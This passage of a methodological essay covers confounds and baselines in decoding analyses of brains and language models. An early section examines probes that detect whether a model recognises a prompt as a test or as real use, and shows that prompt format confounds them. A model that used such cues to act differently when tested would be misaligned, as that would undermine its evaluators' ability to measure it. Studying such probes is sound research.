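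| Purpose and format | Source | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark | Three standard tests: MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual | Users' first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

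A probe that used only format would classify every benchmark-style prompt as evaluation and every casual prompt as deployment. The standard probe came close to this. It was almost perfect on the two combinations it had been trained on, but its average accuracy over all four was only 51%. Results were similar at every network depth Devbunova tested. Rewriting the chat messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the prompts' layout rather than to their style.

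Rewriting can introduce new confounds. The model that produced the benchmark versions sometimes filled in an answer, which real benchmark questions do not include. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the standard probe classified only 55 to 70% of the rewritten prompts as evaluation, so the effect of format looked smaller than it was.

Training on all four combinations clearly stopped the probe from relying on format. However, the experiment doesn't establish Nayan and colleagues' claim that the result recovers a genuine signal of context. All the deployment prompts came from ShareGPT and all the evaluation prompts came from other collections, so a probe could have scored 100% by detecting the topics ShareGPT users ask about. The test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts, so they couldn't reveal this problem. The opening line of a MuTual dialogue also need not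 contain any sign that it belongs to a test, so the perfect score on those prompts is a little suspicious.

Two further collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, contain harmful requests for testing safety, and both probes classified all of them as deployment. Either the probes do not detect evaluation in general, or these requests look just like what a real user might write. Devbunova acknowledges that the study covers one model and only linear probes, and that some of the prompts are stand-ins for the intended condition. A stronger test would use casual evaluation prompts and real chats from collections not used in training.

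*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) includes such a test for probes that detect whether a model's statements are true. Some earlier probes did not distinguish truth from compliance, because true statements in their training data tended to follow instructions. The researchers added training examples in which truth and instructions conflicted. The new probe's AUROC was 0.98 on models playing characters who contradict the facts, and 1 on three separate datasets built around suspected confounds. In two other models, the AUROC on these tests was at least 0.9.

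### Matching distributions

Some confounds, such as prompt length, have too many values to cross with the property. Devbunova controlled for length by matching instead. The benchmark prompts had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the chat messages. Devbunova divided the range of lengths into 30 bins and drew equal numbers of benchmark prompts and chat messages from each bin, which gave 1,076 of each.

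This is safer than matching averages. If every living noun has six letters, and half the nonliving nouns have three letters and half have nine, the average lengths are equal, but length still predicts the class perfectly. A linear classifier could use length if some neurons respond to very short words and others to very long ones.

However, the matching applied only to the standard pair of conditions. The rewritten messages were slightly longer than the benchmark prompts, and the MuTual lines were shorter. Length could therefore still help the probe trained on all four combinations, for instance by separating MuTual lines from chat messages. Researchers who match some conditions and then train on others have to match those too.

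Matching also discards data. The original set has only 40 long nouns for living things and 40 short nouns for nonliving things, so matching on length leaves 40 nouns in each combination of category and length, or 160 of the 400. The remaining nouns may also be less typical. A researcher who looks for more long names of living things will soon be using less familiar words, such as "rhododendron", which replaces a difference in length with a difference in familiarity.

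The most thorough approach is to match stimuli in pairs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, with each pair matched in task, style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair presents the task as a user's request and the other as part of a test. Matching the prompts by topic removes the problem with ShareGPT's topics. But the prompts in a pair differ only in the wording that marks one as a test, so the probe may respond to words like "benchmark" rather than to anything the model infers from them.

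### Training under one condition and testing under another

Cross-decoding can control for a confound without balancing it. A classifier trained on written nouns can use their length, but length will not help it classify pictures.

Dirani and Pylkkänen (2023), in *MEG Evidence That Modality-Independent Conceptual Representations Encode Visual but Not Lexical Representations*, trained classifiers to identify which of 16 concepts a person was reading about, then tested them on recordings of the same person looking at pictures. They matched the animate and inanimate words on eight variables, including length and frequency. This gave little protection against confounds, because the classifiers had to identify individual words, and words within each group could still differ in length. Testing on pictures gave more protection, and decoding succeeded from about 250 to 600 milliseconds after the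 stimulus appeared.

Classifiers trained on pictures did not work when tested on words. Dirani and Pylkkänen suggest that these classifiers rely on visual details that words do not evoke. Success in one direction is enough to show that something carries over, but a researcher who had tested only from pictures to words would have missed it.

A confound present in both conditions can carry over too. In this experiment, people pressed one button for animate things and another for inanimate ones, using the same fingers for words and pictures. If half the concepts were animate, a classifier that detected only the finger movement would score 12.5%, twice the chance level of 6.25% (1 in 16).

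Alejandro, Ikink and colleagues (2026) handled this more carefully in *Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex links abstract planning to motor execution*. Fifty people learned to translate pairs of coloured shapes into four-character codes. A red square followed by a blue triangle meant "# & & #", and so did a yellow diamond followed by a green circle. Reversing the order of either pair gave "& # # &". On each trial, the shapes appeared and vanished, the person planned the code during several seconds of blank screen, and then two labelled buttons appeared for typing it.

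The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the two codes during planning with one pair of shapes, and tested it during typing with the other pair. The classifier couldn't rely on the colours and shapes in the training trials, because they did not occur in the test trials. It couldn't rely on finger movements either, because the button labels changed places at random. The same code required left-right-right-left on some trials and right-left-left-right on others, and participants didn't know which until planning was over.

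Alejandro and colleagues repeated this analysis around every point in the brain and found nothing significant after correcting for the number of tests. Without correction, three clusters appeared at p < 0.001, one of them in dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. A separate similarity analysis of the planning period did find a significant cluster there after correction (p = 0.014). There is therefore fairly good evidence that this region registers the code during planning, but only weak evidence that the same pattern returns during typing.

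The design also doesn't control for other differences between the two codes that were present in both phases, so these would carry over. For example, one person might find "# & & #" easier to remember, and another might find it harder, as with the apples and bananas. Using more codes would make such an explanation less likely.

Cross-decoding is a harder test to pass than ordinary decoding, and a failure can have more than one explanation. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes trained to predict how well language learners write became less accurate on new collections of texts. The paper attributes this to the probes having learned the learners' language and the topics of the texts. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained to predict whether a model's answer is correct mostly failed on other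 tasks. As with Marks and Tegmark's truth directions, either confounds or a different representation for each task could explain the failure.

### How many arbitrary groupings are decodable

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, showed how much can be decoded when the same conditions appear in training and test. Two monkeys saw one of four images on each trial and had to either release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses earned a reward for two of the images but not for the other two. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images changed without warning. Four images under two sets of rules (the "contexts") make eight types of trial, which can be divided into two groups of four in

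$$\frac{1}{2}\binom{8}{4} = 35$$

ways. Three of these groupings have an obvious meaning: context, correct action and reward. Using recordings of 1,378 neurons from the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas, the researchers could decode nearly all 35.

This seriously weakens the argument from several related properties. Someone who tested only context, action and reward would have succeeded on all three, but they would also have succeeded on almost any arbitrary grouping.

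This is partly expected, because 28 of the 32 groupings without an obvious meaning agree with context, action or reward on six of the eight trial types. A system that represented only those three variables would therefore allow 75% accuracy on these 28. The other four are combinations such as "release in context 1 or hold in context 2", which none of the three variables predicts by itself. Bernardi and colleagues simulated activity that represented only the three variables, each along its own direction. The average accuracy across all 35 groupings was significantly higher in the real recordings than in the simulation, so the neurons must also have distinguished particular combinations of the variables.

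*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* uses red and blue triangles and circles to explain the difference between decodable and general information. Take an extreme case, in which each of the four stimuli activates its own neuron:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
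| Red circle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue triangle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A classifier trained on all four stimuli can decode shape perfectly with the weights (1, −1, 1, −1). It can decode any other grouping just as well by giving each neuron a positive or negative weight to match its stimulus's label. But a classifier trained only on red stimuli learns the weights (1, −1, 0, 0). Both blue stimuli then score 0, so the classifier performs at chance on them. If the activity instead had one direction for shape and another for colour, the classifier trained on red stimuli would work on blue ones.

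Bernardi and colleagues call the accuracy on conditions left out of training "cross-condition generalisation performance", and average it over the possible choices of those conditions. Few of the 35 groupings generalised. After an image appeared, context could be decoded from dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with an accuracy of about 0.9, but accuracy on left-out conditions was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex, just before the image began to affect activity there, accuracy for context on left-out conditions was about 0.8.

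Generalisation for context also fell significantly on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, while the drop in ordinary decoding was not significant. This doesn't establish that generalisation is more closely related to behaviour, because the two drops were similar in size and the estimates for ordinary decoding were much noisier. Generalisation fell by about 0.07 in both prefrontal areas, while ordinary decoding fell by about 0.06 in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.05 in the anterior cingulate.

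A failure to generalise can be temporary. At the beginning of learning in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, neurons that distinguished two contexts with one set of stimuli did not distinguish them with another. By the end, a classifier trained on either set worked on the other.

Scores below chance also need an explanation. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, a classifier was trained to tell whether a person's own position was on the left or right of the screen. It then scored 0.73 for the position of the prey the person had chosen and 0.32 for the position of the prey they had not. The paper interprets 0.32 as a reversed code. Neurons that encoded only the person's own position could produce both scores if the chosen prey was usually on the person's side of the screen and the other prey on the opposite side. Balancing the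 positions against each other would rule out this explanation.

### False positives for invariance

Cross-decoding can succeed with fMRI data even when a representation is not invariant, meaning that neurons do not respond to the target property in the same way in both conditions. Researchers often take successful cross-decoding as evidence of invariance, and Soto and Narasiwodeyar explain in *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests* why this inference can be wrong. A voxel adds up the activity of a very large number of neurons. Suppose one set of neurons responds to faces seen from the front and a separate set responds to faces seen from the side. Suppose also that 80% of each set prefer men's faces in voxel 1 and women's faces in voxel 2. A man's face will then produce the same pattern across the two voxels from either angle, so a classifier trained on front views will work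 on side views even though no neuron responds to both.

The opposite mistake cannot arise this way, because if the neurons respond identically in both conditions, their sums are identical too, and any apparent difference must come from noise. Soto and other colleagues had derived this asymmetry mathematically in *Linking signal detection theory and encoding models to reveal independent neural representations*.

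Soto and Narasiwodeyar tested the argument in primary visual cortex, where many neurons respond to a particular orientation at a particular position. Five people saw striped patterns at four orientations and four positions. Classifiers trained to decode position at one orientation worked at every other orientation in all five people. This would usually count as strong evidence that the neurons encode position regardless of orientation. Cross-decoding of orientation to new positions was misleading in the same way in two of eight analyses.

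Their remedy is to add a test that looks for evidence against invariance. One version checks whether accuracy drops in the new condition. Another, the decoding separability test, compares the whole distribution of the classifier's scores $s$. If $s$ is around 3 and −3 for the two positions in the training condition, but around 1 and −1 in the new one, accuracy can stay at 100% even though the representation has changed. They interpret the two kinds of test together:

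| | Cross-decoding fails | Cross-decoding succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No change detected | Inconclusive | Probably the same or similar representation |
| Change detected | Probably different representations | Inconclusive |

In the experiment, accuracy for position did not drop, but the separability test detected changes in 17 of 20 analyses. The combined result is "inconclusive", which is better than a wrong answer. For orientation, the accuracy test was more sensitive, so both tests are worth running.

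The joint test will put careful studies in the "inconclusive" cell, because few real representations are perfectly invariant and, with enough data, the second test will nearly always detect some change. With little data, the second test may miss a large change. Soto and Narasiwodeyar point out that both tests use the same data and are subject to the same noise, but this does not make them equally sensitive. Reporting the size of the change would be more informative than reporting only whether it is significant.

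How much this matters depends on the claim. If cross-decoding was meant to rule out a confound that exists in only one condition, it has succeeded even if the neurons differ. The problem also comes from adding up neurons, so it matters much less for recordings of single neurons or for probes that use a network's activations directly. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found that probes trained on one kind of grammatical error usually worked on others, but that accuracy was 14% higher on average when training and test used the same kind, with a smaller gap at the end of the sentence. This combination would be inconclusive in fMRI, but in a network the natural interpretation is that part of the signal is common to different errors and part is specific to each.

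### When the property partly consists of the confound

Some combinations of property and confound do not exist. A researcher can find animals with long names and animals with short names, but no animals that lack all the features that make them look like animals. Bracci and colleagues point out that if the brain represents categories through visual features, controlling for all of those features would also remove the category. Evaluation context has a similar problem, because looking like a test is part of what makes something a test.

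Researchers can still separate the property from some of its usual features. In *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023) used objects that look like animals, as a cow-shaped mug does, which provide one of the two missing combinations. The earliest EEG responses to these objects resembled responses to real animals, and the signal that they were objects was weaker and came later. With a standard set of animals and ordinary objects, researchers would have successfully decoded "animate" at both times. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* describes an earlier experiment in which image-recognition networks instead grouped such lookalikes with objects.

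Splitting a vague property into parts also helps. In *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex*, Thorat, Proklova and Peelen (2019) tested two explanations of "animacy", one based on how easily the picture can be recognised as an animal and the other on how much people regard the animal as an agent. They chose animals for which the two explanations made different predictions, and found that each explained a separate part of the fMRI patterns. When a property partly consists of visual features, a crossed design may support, at most, a claim about one of its parts.

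Researchers can also change the participants instead of the stimuli. Bracci and colleagues describe an experiment by van den Hurk and others in which people blind from birth heard sounds associated with faces, bodies, scenes and objects. Classifiers trained on their brain activity also worked on the activity of sighted people looking at pictures. Visual experience could not have shaped the blind participants' activity patterns, although they might have learned about shape through touch.

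### Several properties and two confounds

Crossing three properties with two confounds gives 32 combinations, and some of them may be hard to fill. Fortunately, the researcher doesn't need them all. What matters most is that every property has an agreement rate of 0.5 with every confound and every other property. Eight kinds of noun are enough for this:

| Example | Living | Larger than a shoebox | Found indoors | Length | Frequency |
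|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cow | Yes | Yes | No | Short | Common |
| cup | No | No | Yes | Short | Common |
| newt | Yes | No | No | Short | Rare |
| loom | No | Yes | Yes | Short | Rare |
| professor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Long | Common |
| baseball | No | No | No | Long | Common |
| silverfish | Yes | No | Yes | Long | Rare |
| lighthouse | No | Yes | No | Long | Rare |

To construct the table, the researcher lists all eight combinations of the three properties and pairs each with its opposite, such as a large living thing found outdoors with a small nonliving thing found indoors. Each pair then gets a different one of the four combinations of length and frequency. Half the nouns in each of these four combinations have any given property, so a classifier that uses both length and frequency still scores 50% for all three properties. With 50 nouns of each kind, the set has 400 nouns. Statisticians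 call this a fractional factorial design.

In the table, all the short living things are found outdoors and all the long ones indoors, so the saving creates a problem if the researcher trains a classifier for "living" on short nouns and tests it on long ones. If the system represents only location, the classifier will learn that outdoor things are living and get every long noun wrong. If the system represents "living" and location equally strongly, the two will cancel, and the classifier will perform at chance even though the system represents "living".

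Using sixteen kinds of noun solves this problem, because each combination of the three properties can appear once with short nouns and once with long ones. For half of the combinations, the short nouns are common and the long ones rare, and the reverse is true for the other half. The researcher can then train a decoder on short nouns and test it on long ones, or train it on common nouns and test it on rare ones, without confounding the properties with each other.

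In principle, "edible" can be added to the eight-kind table in two ways, but one requires living, edible things that are larger than a shoebox and found indoors, and the other requires nonliving, edible things that are small and found outdoors. In practice, the researcher could include some edible nouns in the kinds that allow them, balance them for length and frequency, and accept that "edible" will be associated with some of the other properties. The formula from the property-set argument gives the score each association could produce.

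The yes-or-no columns can also hide differences. The short living nouns might average three letters and the short nonliving ones five, so the researcher still has to match the distributions of length and frequency within each category of the table. Each cross-validation fold must then leave out equal numbers of every kind of noun. Otherwise the training sets become unbalanced even though the full set is balanced, as in the four-run example.

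## Baselines that a decoding score has to beat

A probe can score above chance on almost any system that receives the stimuli, so researchers also need baselines that are harder to beat. They can train the same probe on arbitrary labels, run the same analysis on a network with random weights, or train a classifier on simple features of the stimuli instead of on the activity.

### Arbitrary labels for the same words

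A probe with many weights can succeed by memorising. In an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), a probe learns to recognise the activations for the word "walk" and label them "verb". It will then label "walk" correctly in most new sentences, even if the network represents nothing about grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how accurate a probe can become by memorising.

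Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, which means giving each word in a sentence one of 45 grammatical labels. They probed ELMo, an early language model. To build the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. If "walk" drew "adjective", it counted as an adjective in every sentence. They drew each tag about as often as it occurs in real text, so that guessing common tags would help equally in both tasks. Knowing grammar is useless for the random tags. The probe has to identify each word from its activations and remember the tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

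$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones. Its small advantage on the real tags may therefore come from its greater capacity to memorise. Using fewer hidden units or fewer training sentences helped, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training and was the most popular way to constrain probes, did not. On a harder task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, a nonlinear probe scored 92.3% on the real labels and 93.0% on the random ones.

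Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes there use it as a shortcut.

A probe can memorise random tags only for words it was trained on, so memorising helps only if the same words appear in training and test. In the 400-noun study, where every test noun is new, any probe will score about 50% on a control task, however powerful it is. Selectivity is therefore the accuracy on the real task minus 50 points. The control task is still worth running, because a score above 50% would show that test data had leaked into training. Control tasks are much more informative when stimuli repeat. Kilgallen and colleagues in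 effect ran one when they sorted repeated images into made-up categories, as did Bernardi and colleagues when they grouped trials arbitrarily.

Assigning random labels to individual examples is a weaker check than assigning them to words. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained probes for four concepts (ambition, investigation, democracy and envy) on sentences that a language model had written in matched pairs. As one control, they trained the probe on randomised labels and tested it on the real ones. They interpret a drop in accuracy as a sign that the probe relies on a meaningful relationship between activations and labels. But a probe that used only sentence length would also lose accuracy, because the random labels have no relation to length either. They also compressed the activations and found that probes with fewer than 80 parameters were still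 accurate. This makes memorising unlikely, but a probe may need only one parameter to use a confound such as length.

### What control tasks miss

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same label. The best strategy is to memorise each word's label, so the control score measures how well a probe can do that, not how well it could learn grammar from context by itself.

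The control score also depends on the network. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier. The method reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other results suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels can only come from the probe. I expect that a network that keeps words clearly distinct makes memorising easier, so low selectivity may partly reflect good activations.

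Probes can take other shortcuts too. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained probes to identify a word's neighbours from the activations for that word alone. In BERT, another early language model, the probes identified the next word up to 62.3% of the time and the previous word up to 51.2%, out of a vocabulary of 8,282. At the input layer, neither figure was above about 12%. A probe could therefore learn to label "love" as a noun when it follows "the", even if the activations don't encode parts of speech. A control task can't detect this because its random tags don't depend on the neighbouring words.

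Researchers can design a control task around a suspected confound instead. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would work when patched into the model. Activations from earlier in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The paper used two controls:

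- **One random label per position.** A probe can learn these labels only by detecting where in the reasoning the activation came from.
- **Real labels shuffled within each position.** This keeps the relationship between position and success but breaks every other relationship with the label.

All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on labels shuffled within positions, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. Position therefore cannot account for the whole score, although something else that varies within a position still could.

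### How many bits the labels take

Accuracy shows how well a probe ends up doing, but not how hard the labels were to learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both at once. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block at full price. Both then train identical probes on that block, and Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all $n$ labels. With $K$ classes and blocks ending at $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S = n$, the total is

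$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels assigns to the next block. A rule that the probe can learn from a few examples makes most blocks cheap. Labels that it has to memorise word by word stay expensive for longer.

At ELMo's input layer, a probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), so selectivity, the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones, was negative. But the random tags had a description length of 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs at this layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight cases, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*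 (2026) uses such probes.

A short description of the labels means that something easy to learn predicts them, but it doesn't identify what that something is. For example, the 400 living-or-nonliving labels take 400 bits to encode with no information about the nouns. Knowing each noun's length reduces this to about 289 bits, plus a very small number of bits for learning the rule.

### Networks with random weights

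An untrained baseline is the score of the same analysis on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so its score shows how much a probe can get from the input and the architecture.

Early work on sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers, found that some untrained encoders did surprisingly well. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, tested ten simple properties of sentences on three encoders trained in eight ways. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, built encoders that combined pretrained word vectors using random weights. On ten tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a review, the trained encoder InferSent beat the best random encoder by an average of only 1.7 points. SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train, scored 0.4 points lower than the best random encoder,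 though it used older word vectors.

The baseline also has to have as many dimensions as the representation being tested. Wieting and Kiela classified questions by type with 81.5% accuracy by averaging 300-dimensional word vectors. Randomly projecting these vectors into 4,096 dimensions raised accuracy to 88.8%. A classifier has more weights in the larger space, and classes are more likely to be linearly separable there if the mapping is nonlinear. InferSent, which also has 4,096 dimensions, scored 90.8%, which is 9.3 points above the simple average but only 2 above the random projection.

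A decoder can score well on a vision network whose weights are all random. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently. All three were decodable above chance from the upper layers of two untrained networks, and colour was perfectly decodable from one of the layers. In another set of images, which showed large letters made of small letters, both the large and the small letter could be decoded from an untrained network with over 60% accuracy, where chance was 4.3%. Being able to decode shape, texture and colour from a trained network therefore doesn't show that training produced the representations of them.

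### Why random weights preserve the input

Random weights scramble the input but rarely erase it. Suppose an untrained language model gives each word $w$ its own random vector $e_w$, and a review of $n$ words contains $w$ a total of $c_w$ times. Ignoring word order, the average vector for the review is

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_w c_w e_w,$$

and a linear probe with weights $v$ computes

$$v \cdot \bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_w c_w \,(v \cdot e_w).$$

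The probe therefore counts words, giving each word $w$ a score of $v \cdot e_w$. Random vectors in hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so training can give "awful" a negative score and "superb" a positive one without changing the scores of other words much. Later layers mix the words together, but in most language models each layer adds its output to its input, so much of the information survives.

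The same argument applies to confounds. Language models split many long words into several pieces, so even an untrained model can encode a noun's length. In the original 400-noun set, a probe on this model could approach 80% for "living" even though the model had learned nothing about animals.

### Testing against many random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of voxels tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a version of the language model BERT with random weights. As the model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of its activity correlated with positive or negative sentiment at $p < 0.05$, without correction,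 and a probe decoded sentiment with nontrivial accuracy.

Correcting for multiple tests removes the salmon's result, but it can't solve the problem for probes whose success is real and comes from the input. The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained network with many randomised copies of it. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the trained network's score and $T^{(b)}$ is the score of the $b$-th of $B$ copies, the p-value is

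$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

If 12 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, $\hat p$ is 13/101, or about 0.13. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible $\hat p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 is the fewest that can give a value below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applied this test to three tasks, with 100 randomised networks each time:

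| What the probe predicts | Network | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer is much better | No layer is significantly better |
| Part of speech | BERT | Better | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160m | Much better | The final layers are clearly better |

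BERT may still represent sentiment despite this result. Counting words already works well on film reviews, which leaves little room for improvement. The trained network's advantage also grew in the later layers, and with 1,000 sentences the test may have missed a real difference. The paper makes a similar point about parts of speech, where much of the information is already available from the individual words.

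For the place names, the researchers randomised only the later layers and kept the trained word vectors. Those vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The comparison shows only what the later layers contribute. Randomising the word vectors too would test whether the model learned geography. The paper also suggests rotating the activations at random as a baseline, but this is useless for a linear probe with the usual squared penalty on its weights, because the probe can rotate its weights to match and get the same score.

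If a decoding score beats those from random networks, the input and architecture alone can't explain it, but it could still reflect a confound that the trained network learned to register, as with the chess probes. Kunz and Kuhlmann point out that a trained language model may simply preserve more information about neighbouring words than a random one does. Training can also make prompt format or text length easier to decode, since both help to predict the next word.

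A score below the untrained baseline also needs careful interpretation, because training can make even useful features less decodable. When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to classify one feature, the other features became less decodable than before training, though still above chance. When shape and colour both predicted the correct answer perfectly, the network favoured colour, and shape became less decodable in some layers than in the untrained network.

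Combining baselines can help to interpret a close result. Hewitt and Liang found that an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors gave 96.3% accuracy for parts of speech, almost the same as ELMo's second layer (96.6%). But selectivity was only 20.6 for the untrained network, compared with 31.4 for the second layer, so the probes probably reached similar scores in different ways. Description length also separates ELMo from an untrained network more clearly than accuracy does. Voita and Titov found accuracies of 97.8% for ELMo's first layer and 95.7% for a randomised version, but encoding the labels took 192 kilobits with the trained layer and 294 with the randomised one.

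### A classifier that sees only simple features

Researchers can train a baseline classifier on simple features of the stimuli. This works for studies of both brains and networks, whereas neuroscientists have no untrained copy of a volunteer's brain to use as a baseline. For single words, the features might be length, frequency and letter combinations. For longer texts, they might include word counts, punctuation and the number of digits. For pictures, a researcher can start with the pixels and then use a simple model of early visual cortex, which measures how strongly edges of each orientation and size appear at each position. The classifier gets the same labels and the same training and test split as the main analysis.

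Combining features matters because many weak clues can add up to a strong one. The baseline classifier also needs features from the whole stimulus. Abdelwahab and colleagues found that probes on the input layer performed close to chance when they used only the last token. This baseline is easy to beat because the last token of a sentence is often punctuation. In "I aim to reach a million followers this year", one of their examples of ambition, a classifier that counted all the words could use "aim" and "reach".

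*Excess Separability*, by Florian Braun, shows how well a classifier can do without using the model under test. The paper concerns benchmark contamination, which occurs when a language model's training data includes test questions. Researchers have tried to detect it by training a probe to separate texts the model was trained on from texts it wasn't. One dataset for this purpose, WikiMIA, uses older Wikipedia texts as the first group and newer ones as the second. A classifier separated the two groups with about 86% accuracy using only word and letter patterns, simple counts, and how predictable the texts were to an unrelated language model. A probe that scores 86% on WikiMIA therefore provides no evidence that the model remembers anything. The same kind of classifier scored between 49% and 52% on two parts of the Pile, a large text collection already split into training and validation sets,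 so a probe's success there would be much harder to explain by the texts alone.

Researchers can subtract the baseline's score from the probe's, but the result depends on how well the baseline classifier learns. Braun simulated data with no contamination and gave the baseline different numbers of features. With 96 features it reached 65% accuracy, but with 1,200 it reached only 57%, because it had too few examples to estimate so many weights. The probe therefore seemed to beat the baseline more often, and false positives rose from 3% to 99%. Since adding features can weaken the baseline, researchers should try several sizes and report the strongest baseline.

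Braun instead tested how the probe's accuracy changed across layers, so any baseline that is the same at every layer cancels out. But differences in wording can also be easier to decode from some layers than from others. Braun estimated this variation across layers by splitting unseen texts into two groups that differed in wording about as much as the original groups did, and then subtracted it.

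The method's best test was a model that other researchers had deliberately contaminated with a random subset of the questions in PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning. The text alone gave about 51% accuracy, as expected after a random split. The four tests varied whether the questions were repeated 7 or 50 times in training and whether the probe read the full item or only the question. Only one was significant ($p = 0.0075$), and it was for 7 repetitions, although 50 should have left a stronger trace.

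The correction was unreliable because it depended on how the unseen texts were split. Over eight splits, its standard deviation was 1.31 times that of the distribution used to calculate the p-value. If the two sources of error are independent, including both makes that distribution $\sqrt{1 + 1.31^2} \approx 1.65$ times as wide. This raised the p-value to 0.0745, and Braun did not claim a detection. A baseline, like a decoding score, is estimated from limited data, so researchers should repeat it with different splits and include its uncertainty in the comparison.

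### Comparing whole profiles

Comparing raw accuracies can understate what a brain represents. A pixel classifier works with noiseless images, while an EEG classifier works with noisy recordings, so an EEG score of 60% may reflect the brain's real knowledge of the categories even if the pixel classifier scores 90%. But a brain score above a length-only baseline may also come from a simple feature that the baseline left out. Looking at the pattern of scores across a set of properties helps with both problems.

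In the table, the two baselines use the original 400 nouns, and all the scores except those in the "length only" row are invented. The last column is a control task like the one for positions in a chain of reasoning. The researcher shuffles the "living" labels among the short nouns and, separately, among the long ones. After shuffling, 80% of the short nouns and 20% of the long ones are still labeled "living", but within each group the label no longer depends on whether the noun names a living thing.

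| | Living | Edible | Larger than a shoebox | Found indoors | "Living", shuffled within length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Length and frequency | 81% | 60% | 52% | 58% | 80% |
| Language model | 82% | 68% | 71% | 66% | 66% |
| Brain recording A | 62% | 54% | 51% | 53% | 62% |
| Brain recording B | 60% | 57% | 63% | 58% | 54% |

With enough data, recording A's scores might be reliably above chance for all four real properties. Length alone cannot explain this, since it predicts 50% for three of them. Length and frequency together can, if the recording registers them with a lot of noise, which moves every predicted score toward chance. If each score keeps only 40% of its distance from 50%, the length-and-frequency baseline predicts 62%, 54%, 51% and 53%, exactly the scores of recording A. There is therefore no reason to think that this recording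 contains anything about meaning.

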